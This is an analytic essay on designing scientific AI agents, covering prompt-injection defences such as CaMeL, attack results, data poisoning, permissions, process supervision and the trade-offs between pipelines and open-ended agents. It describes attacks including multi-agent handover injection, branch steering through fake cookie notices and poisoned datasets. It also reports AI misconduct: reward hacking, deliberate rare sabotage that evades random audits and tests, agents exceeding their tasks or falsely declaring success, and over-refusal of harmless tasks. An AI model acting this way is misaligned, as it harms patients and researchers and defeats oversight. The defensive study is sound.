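In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They suggest building more limited agents on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a damaging action. They describe six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

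| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from prewritten actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before any of them returns data | Change the inputs to later calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
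| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the system reads any untrusted data | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before that point |

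With the second pattern, the agent in the anaemia case would commit to aligning the reads, calling variants, looking them up and writing a report. The hostile database entry would arrive too late to add an upload, but it could still change the report's contents. Harmless-looking tools can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files. A prompt injection could make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

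CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns and adds checks on the data. It works like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model with no tools reads the text. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
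4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies that people wrote.

For the anaemia case, a simplified program might be:

```
entries = look_up(variants)
classes = reader("Harmful, harmless or uncertain?", entries)
send_report(classes, "Dr Okafor")
```

The program separates control from data, so a hostile entry can't change the three calls the planning model has already fixed, only the values that pass between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the labels are there because an attacker can also manipulate the data in a correctly chosen call. For instance, a policy could allow patient data to go only to the patient's doctors. If an attacker changed the recipient's address in the database the program reads, the policy would block the call. But the labels can't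 show whether "harmless" is the right answer.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the protection and drawbacks of CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used CaMeL without data policies, so their results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The tasks involved email, banking, workplace chat and travel. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 for each model and setting.

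| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a tool's output showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add it, but a CaMeL agent could follow only the branches already in its program. A CaMeL agent that found low coverage in *U2AF1* would have the same problem unless its plan already included a way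 to investigate.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL had drawbacks for it but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks might succeed. Ma and colleagues' results support this warning. A filter called PIGuard blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded after software rewrote the attacks in response to earlier results. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

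The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents treated the database's contents as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a third agent. That agent's planning model read the whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

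The extended version addresses this by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The extension lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. The protection is incomplete because the interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies.

Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, which a lab might need for an instrument with no programming interface. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan before seeing the screen. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for tasks with ordinary tools. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

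Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that works without adding a step to the plan. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent will follow the plan and click on it. They call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) argues that such agents need protection for their data as well as their plan, and introduces 101 tasks for testing it. Fixed workflows have the same weakness. If a rule skips quality control for samples marked "already checked", anyone who can edit that label can decide which samples are checked.

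### False data without instructions

An attacker can plant false data instead of giving the model an instruction. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, altered real datasets on five topics, such as immigration and fertility rates in Europe. They made two false versions of each, one to contradict a finding and one to exaggerate it. They then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research the topics without naming a dataset. The false data looked public to the test agents, but only they could see it.

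In 49.56% of 450 runs, agents reported a false finding from manipulated data and gave no warning about the data. They noticed the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Some agents that found both the real and the manipulated versions questioned the methods behind the real one. CaMeL's separation of plan and data wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent can follow its plan exactly and still analyse false numbers.

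A fixed workflow can avoid the search by naming one dataset and storing a fingerprint of the file. If an attacker later uploads a false version, it has no effect on the workflow. But if the workflow's author chose a false dataset, every run repeats the error, as happened with the faulty reference genome.

Gyevnár and colleagues had more success with a written audit procedure. The audit required the agent to look for papers that cite the dataset, check signs of its reputation, search for statistical oddities, compare it with related data and consider deliberate manipulation. With the audit, the agent never reported a false finding without detecting the problem or giving a warning, although it still used the false data in 40% of runs. When the agent was only told to be a rigorous scientist, 16.67% of runs still produced a false finding. The required check helped more than general advice, though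 attackers might learn to produce data that passes it.

*Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, a US Department of Energy draft by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, also recommends controlling data where it enters a workflow. It advises recording the source, time, provenance and access limits of all incoming data, which makes a false dataset easier to trace.

### Permissions for a step and for a whole run

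An agent can cause damage even without an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant with full command-line access might delete many files by accident. A lab that knows the steps in advance can give each step only the access it needs. The table shows how this might work for variant calling.

| Step | Data it can read | Where it can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the reference genome | None | Reference folder | One website |
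| Fill the route slot | The clinic's note | One record | The model service |
| Align, sort, call and filter | Reads, reference and route | Results folder | None |
| Send the report | Finished report | Hospital records | Hospital system only |

No step can both read the patient's DNA and connect to the open internet, so the aligner could not upload the reads even if somebody had tampered with it.

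An open-ended agent may need any of these permissions at any time, so the simplest solution is to grant all of them for the whole run. The model's choices then determine whether patient data stays in the lab. If the agent can also write and run Python, that permission alone lets it do anything its account can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI agents that acted far outside their task during an evaluation.

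A lab can narrow an agent's permissions without fixing all of its steps. For example, it can give the agent local copies of the reads and the variant database, but no internet connection. The agent can still choose its own analysis, but it can't look up anything the lab didn't copy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend such isolated environments and tools that do less than the standard ones. The "find" command can run other programs on the files it finds, so they suggest a version that only searches. An agent should also never have more access than the person using it.

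Another option, used by Progent, is to set the permissions from the user's request and update them during the run. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Attacks tailored to the system succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. This approach protects less than a fixed list of steps does but leaves the agent more freedom.

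A lab could instead ask a person to approve every sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. Some attacks also avoid the approval step. A coding agent under an attacker's control can add a harmful package to the program's list of requirements and leave the user to install it when the program fails.

A step with tight permissions can still make mistakes in the actions it is allowed to take. For example, the last step in the table has to write to the hospital's records, so it can enter a wrong result there.

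### When a model's aims differ from its users'

Training can also leave a model with aims that its users don't share. If training rewards results that score well, a model may learn to raise the score without doing the work properly. The coding agent that got a perfect score by removing the markers for its faked tool calls illustrates this behavior.

Ought (2022), a non-profit AI research lab, argued for supervising how a system reaches a result rather than only the result. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for its final results, while in a process-based system people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each one. For example, an outcome-based business adviser might learn from the profits that followed past decisions. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged to be good before their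 results were known.

Ought gives two main reasons for preferring the second approach. It can work where the outcome isn't available for training, as in long-range forecasting or theoretical research. It also gives the system less opportunity to exploit a flawed measure of success.

Reppert and colleagues applied this idea to questions about science in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). A developer starts with a simple procedure, compares its answers with reference answers, and uses a visual record of the run to find the step that failed. The developer then changes that step or divides it into smaller ones, and tests again. The language model makes occasional choices, but a person designs the steps, so the result is close to a fixed workflow. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts. The best-performing procedure isn't always the easiest to supervise, so the researchers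 also had to balance accuracy against ease of supervision.

A fixed workflow supervises a model's process only while the workflow runs, and it doesn't change how a company trained the model. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that using this kind of supervision in training is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model gets its reward from a supervisor's approval of each step rather than from what happens later.

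Some evidence suggests that supervising steps can help in training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for scoring maths solutions was more reliable when it learned from feedback on each step. OpenAI said it didn't know how far this would apply outside maths. A step in a proof is often clearly right or wrong, whereas choosing a variant filter may require judgment.

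Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to change the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had given them, such as self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would help researchers without acting independently. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes the design as prioritizing explanation and transparency. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. In a lab, it might estimate the danger of a proposed action before the harness allows that action.

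A fixed workflow takes away the model's choice of plan, but the model may still have unwanted aims. Building a capable model without such aims would go further, but it is much harder, and developers would also have to find a way to show that they had succeeded. Even then, somebody could put the model in a loop with tools and a goal, and the combined system could act as an agent.

A capable model with harmful aims could still do harm within fixed steps. For example, the model filling the clinic's route slot could deliberately return "inherited" for one tumour sample in every 500 samples. If the clinic rechecked 100 samples at random, it would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of these errors. Testing every possible run wouldn't help much, because those tests show what the workflow does after each answer, not which answer the model will give for a particular patient. If the model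 could also tell test samples from real ones, it could pass every test.

The fixed steps still limit the damage because the model can't delete the log or give itself more access, and each answer affects only one patient. The clinic can also have a person or a different model choose the route independently, then investigate any disagreement. Comparing two routes is much easier than comparing two complete plans from an agent, though two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

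A slot that holds prose is harder to protect, because a well-written report can persuade a doctor that a harmful variant is harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research showing that lay users often rely too much on algorithms, while experts often ignore useful advice. A fixed workflow could make overreliance worse if a doctor hears that experts validated every step and doesn't realise that a model wrote the interpretation. The report should show which values came from a tested tool and which sentences came from a model.

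### Approved steps with a harmful result

A fixed workflow serves the purpose of the people who wrote it. If they build one to design a poison, a schema gate will check the types of the inputs and let the steps run. An open-ended agent with no other safeguards is no safer if its user wants to design a poison.

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, distinguish users who ask directly for something harmful from users who divide the work into harmless-looking parts. A fixed workflow may make the second approach easier, because a model that fills one slot may receive only a request for a temperature or a quantity. An agent given the whole goal might recognise the danger and refuse.

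Refusals aren't a reliable safeguard either, and they can block legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their security benchmark, perhaps because the setting resembled an attack.

Tang and colleagues also describe unintended harm, such as a dangerous by-product of a legitimate experiment. Suppose a laboratory robot runs two approved reactions and puts the waste from both in the same container, where it produces a toxic gas. Each reaction is safe by itself, and both steps work as planned. A check of the whole workflow would catch the problem only if somebody had listed the waste as an output and written a rule about mixing it. An agent might notice an unexpected sensor reading and stop, but it could also choose the dangerous combination itself.

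The paper proposes safeguards for the user, the model and the surroundings. Users would need training and a licence, and their logs would be audited regularly. Developers would make models better at recognising risks. Labs would supervise the use of tools and respond to feedback from the environment. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test how well these measures work. But licences, audits and physical safety systems, such as a gas alarm that shuts down the robot, don't depend on whether a person or a model chose the steps.

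## Why developers move toward open-ended agents

A fixed workflow is usually easier to audit and secure than an agent, but somebody has to build it. The FORTHought developers, for example, had to interview a student and correct their first version to capture a single method. A lab with twenty kinds of analysis would have to repeat something like this twenty times, and revise the workflows whenever its research questions changed. An agent can start on any of the twenty with a goal and a set of general tools.

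Agents need some preparation too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bohrium + SciMaster*, argue that agents often fail in real labs because people designed scientific software for other people, with hidden settings and non-standard file formats. They propose a shared platform that gives each tool a stable interface and records every run. Building these interfaces is also a lot of work, but developers do it once per tool and can then use the tool in many analyses. (Many of the paper's authors work for DP Technology, and the platform charges for some of its services.)

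### When a pipeline pays for itself

Suppose a pipeline takes 40 hours to build, and each run then needs 0.1 hours (six minutes) of review. An agent takes 2 hours to set up, but someone has to spend an hour reviewing each run. After *n* runs, the pipeline has cost 40 + 0.1*n* hours of people's time and the agent 2 + *n* hours. The two are equal when

*n* = (40 − 2) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 42

The agent is cheaper up to this number of runs, after which the pipeline is cheaper. The table shows how the break-even point moves if AI lowers the cost of writing the pipeline or reviewing the agent's work. All figures are invented for illustration.

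| Situation | Hours to build the pipeline | Hours to review each agent run | Break-even point (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 1 | 42 |
| AI writes most of the pipeline | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Better checks shorten the review | 40 | 0.25 | 253 |
| Both | 8 | 0.25 | 40 |

Better AI therefore doesn't always favour agents. If it cuts both costs, as in the last row, the break-even point hardly moves.

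Which approach takes less time also depends on how varied the work is. If a lab runs one analysis 200 times, the pipeline takes 60 hours and the agent 202. If it runs twenty different analyses ten times each, it needs twenty pipelines, which take 820 hours in total, while the agent takes 240 even if each analysis needs its own setup.

The agent also has an advantage when the research question changes. Suppose each change requires 10 hours of work on the pipeline and none on the agent. The pipeline saves 0.9 hours per run, so it must run at least 12 times between changes to make up those 10 hours.

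These calculations leave out the time spent fixing mistakes. If the agent makes one more serious error than the pipeline per 100 runs, and each error takes 20 hours to fix, the agent takes an extra 0.2 hours per run and the break-even point falls to about 35. The calculations also apply only if both designs can do the job. In the dark matter study, the pipeline succeeded so much less often than the agent that it would have been a poor choice even if it needed less review.

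### The argument from competition

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people towards agents even if they would prefer something safer. Branwen was responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could be a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would choose the best action and carry it out.

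This distinction differs slightly from the one between fixed workflows and open-ended agents. A fixed workflow can act without asking anyone, for example by sending a report, and an open-ended agent can be limited to giving advice. But Branwen's argument applies to both distinctions, because tools and fixed workflows both limit what the AI can decide.

The first part of the argument is economic. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If a person's review takes half of the total time, even an AI that finishes its part instantly can only double the speed. As the AI gets faster, the review takes a larger share of the remaining time, so developers gain more by removing the person.

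Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with help from a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves that different programs suggested. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The second part of Branwen's argument is that agents will also be better at finding things out, because they can choose which data to collect and when to stop. Similarly, a clinical trial that checks its results along the way can often finish with only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only give an answer, so it can do anything a tool can do.

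The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges. Agents often haven't learned this. In Sochat and Milroy's test, for example, one agent added a filter that nobody had asked for. The clinical trial is a better argument for flexible rules than for open-ended agents, because people normally write down the stopping rule before the trial begins, and a fixed workflow with a branch can apply such a rule.

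The main reply to the economic argument is that buyers care about more than speed. A drug company gains little from getting a result sooner if it can't justify that result to an inspector. Under the current draft of the EU's Annex 22, drug companies couldn't use a language model for critical decisions. The industrial experts in Strickland and colleagues' paper also valued repeatability.

The roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in commercial use, which found that most run for only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. The teams behind these agents named reliability as the biggest obstacle. The roadmap also raises the question of who is liable when an agent at one institution operates an instrument at another.

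Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That seems right for work where mistakes are minor and easy to see. When mistakes are serious, competition can also favour the more reliable system, and the advantage of agents depends on how quickly their error rates and review costs fall.

### The bitter lesson

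Many AI developers use *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), as an argument against hand-built structure. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the system.

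In chess, many researchers tried to program a human understanding of the game, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, Go systems succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and modern image recognition has dropped most of its hand-designed features.

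A fixed workflow also builds in human knowledge, so a developer who accepts the lesson might expect it to become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the developers added code that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the code became "dead weight".

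The dark matter study partly supports this. A stronger model raised the agent's success rate by more percentage points than the pipeline's, but both rates rose about sixfold, so the pipeline also benefited despite its rules.

There are good reasons not to apply Sutton's lesson too directly to a lab. His examples all have a clear measure of success, such as winning the game or recognising the word. A clinic also wants every patient to get the same analysis, even with a better model.

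Sutton is also writing about the long run, and agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. At a busy lab, a pipeline that needs 42 runs to break even can get there in weeks, long before a new model makes it obsolete. The lesson is a stronger argument against fixing the order of the steps than against using specialist tools, since an agent that calls an aligner still relies on the knowledge of the people who wrote the aligner.

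### The AI Scientist with and without templates

The company Sakana AI and university researchers developed the AI Scientist to automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The first version, released in 2024, started with a template, a working experiment that people had written in code. The system changed the experiment, ran it and wrote up the results.

According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), this often led to short-sighted experiments. The second version no longer needs a template for each topic. It searches a tree of programs, in which each branch is a different attempt. The system tests the attempts, builds on the most promising ones and starts the next stage of research from the best code. This lets it begin with a general idea and explore several ways of testing it.

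The blogger lovkush points out in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* that the published examples for version two still include some human-written code. The new code is generic enough for a wide range of questions, whereas each of the old templates contained one particular experiment.

The system became more flexible but less reliable. According to a note in Sakana's code repository, reported by lovkush, version two doesn't necessarily write better papers than version one, especially if a good template exists. The note also says that version two succeeds less often, and it attributes version one's high success rate to its well-defined templates.

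The best-known test of version two was a real peer review, described in Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*. The researchers submitted three papers it had generated to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored an average of 6.33, which was above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so its standard was fairly low, and three papers are far too few to estimate a success rate.

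*The AI Scientist-v2* also warns in its abstract that checking the system's output takes a lot of time. Dropping the templates therefore meant less work for people before a run but more checking afterwards, as in the break-even example.

A later project gave its agents even less structure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that agents tried to turn four research ideas into papers and failed on three. Some drifted from the planned method when it became difficult, and some declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth idea led to a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for research by AI agents.

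Newer models may need less help. Even the looser 2025 procedure may now hold back a strong model on some tasks, as it seemed to in Xie and colleagues' comparison with a general coding agent.

### What users do, and what scientists want

Data from coding agents show how people behave once they have an agent they find useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code and examines about a million tool calls by other companies' agents.

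The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped, but the longest stretches were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks.

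Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Some of the change could come from users switching off a default setting that asks for approval every time.

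Among other companies' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. A model classified the calls from limited information and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Some of the actions may have been tests. The agents had little autonomy in one of the riskier groups of actions, which involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory.

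Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where it is often easy to test code by running it. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, and much of science is like this.

Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many wanted agents for time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling administration. They hoped this would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

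They also wanted to be able to check the work. Several compared AI answers with the original publications, because a confidently worded summary can contain subtle errors or leave out studies that contradict a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unsuitable for science if researchers can't inspect how the agent produced it or if the agent opened files it wasn't allowed to use.

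Some of the concerns were about learning rather than accuracy. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing.

Seventeen people from an existing network of researchers can't represent scientists in general, and Ai2 didn't ask them to choose between agents and fixed workflows. Their accounts are compatible with either design. For example, a tested pipeline could process the large datasets while an agent handled the one-off jobs.

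### Moving steps back into code

Developers also move in the other direction. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a case at the company Imprint, where programmers posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson wanted an agent to mark each change once it no longer needed a review. The agent read the last ten messages, looked up each change with a tool and added a "merged" symbol to those that were finished.

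This mostly worked, but the agent sometimes put the symbol on unfinished changes, and then nobody reviewed them. The symbol was only useful if people could trust it, so Larson's team added an option for ordinary code to control the steps. The code can use the same tools as the agent and call a model when needed.

The team still starts every new workflow with a model in charge and rewrites it as code only if it proves too slow or unreliable. Larson says Claude Code can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. This is a sensible way to handle the break-even problem because the team doesn't have to guess which tasks will be worth a pipeline. The approach is harder to copy in a lab because a wrong result there may be less obvious than a wrong symbol in a chat channel.

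Anthropic's advice to developers has also changed, though not always in the same direction. In December 2024, it told developers to find the simplest solution and add complexity only when it clearly improved the results. It said a single well-designed model call would be enough for many applications. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later, undated guide for businesses, still tells developers to start simple, but now usually with a single agent. It continues to recommend sequential workflows for compliance checks and other regulated work because they leave a clear audit trail.

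By April 2026, *Agent Harness Design* was advising developers to keep asking which parts of the harness they could remove. It recommends letting the model write code that decides which tool outputs to keep and which to pass straight to another tool. On a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, this approach raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. But the article recommends keeping separate tools with defined inputs for actions that need security checks or an audit trail.

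In late May 2026, Anthropic added "dynamic workflows" to Claude Code (*A harness for every task*, 2026). The model writes a script that coordinates many agents, and ordinary software runs it. In its documentation, Anthropic says this "moves the plan into code". The user can read the script before it runs and save it for reuse. The script can't use random numbers or read the clock, so that a restarted run makes the same calls to its agents.

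Dynamic workflows bring back part of the fixed workflow, except that a model writes the plan and each step can be an agent whose results vary. They can also be expensive, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that they can use far more tokens than an ordinary session. Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice deserves some caution, but the changes fit what one would expect as models improve. Developers leave more of the planning to the model and keep code where they want control or a reusable plan.

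### Does science need autonomous AI?

In the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Mohammad Hosseini (2026) argues that it doesn't. He challenges the common arguments that autonomous research tools will improve health, cut costs and speed up progress on problems such as climate change.

On health, Hosseini replies that science helps people only when it serves human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into instructions for a machine. The supposed cost savings often leave out the people who must supervise the system, check its results and redo faulty work. On climate change, Hosseini says that we already know enough to act, and that autonomous tools use a lot of resources and produce a lot of poor output for people to sort through.

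The point about costs is the strongest, and the break-even example shows how much they can matter. The point about climate change is weaker, because people can know that emissions must fall without knowing how to make a better battery, and an agent might help with that.

Hosseini proposes "AI in the loop" as an alternative, in which people would do the science and AI would check and strengthen it. This avoids turning scientists into inspectors of a machine's work, but it gives up the main attraction of agents, their ability to do work nobody has time for.

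Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose an approach between fixed workflows and open-ended agents. Their July 2026 roadmap, sponsored by the US Department of Energy, comes from a network that wants to connect automated laboratories. They argue that checking a possible discovery is now harder than producing one. One of their examples is a well-known automated materials laboratory whose developers had to publish a correction. Compounds described as new were new only to the prediction system, and even that was untrue of one compound, which had been in the system's training data.

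They think labs can use agents, but that a language model should direct established scientific methods rather than replace them. For example, an agent could decide what to investigate and then use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next experiment based on the results so far. Other software would check the plan against physical laws and test it on a simulated copy of the lab before the lab's instruments carried it out. They describe a model's unpredictability as useful for exploring ideas but a liability once the lab has to commit to one.

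Much of this doesn't exist yet. The roadmap rates its goal for this kind of agent as only partly achieved. It also notes that robots and instruments have improved more slowly than software, so even a flexible agent may have to work with an experimental setup that can do only a few things.

The roadmap also suggests packaging tested workflows as "skills" that agents can find and use, and says no widely used library of scientific procedures exists yet. In a case like *U2AF1*, an agent with such a library would choose what to test but would run alignment and variant calling using the same steps for every patient.
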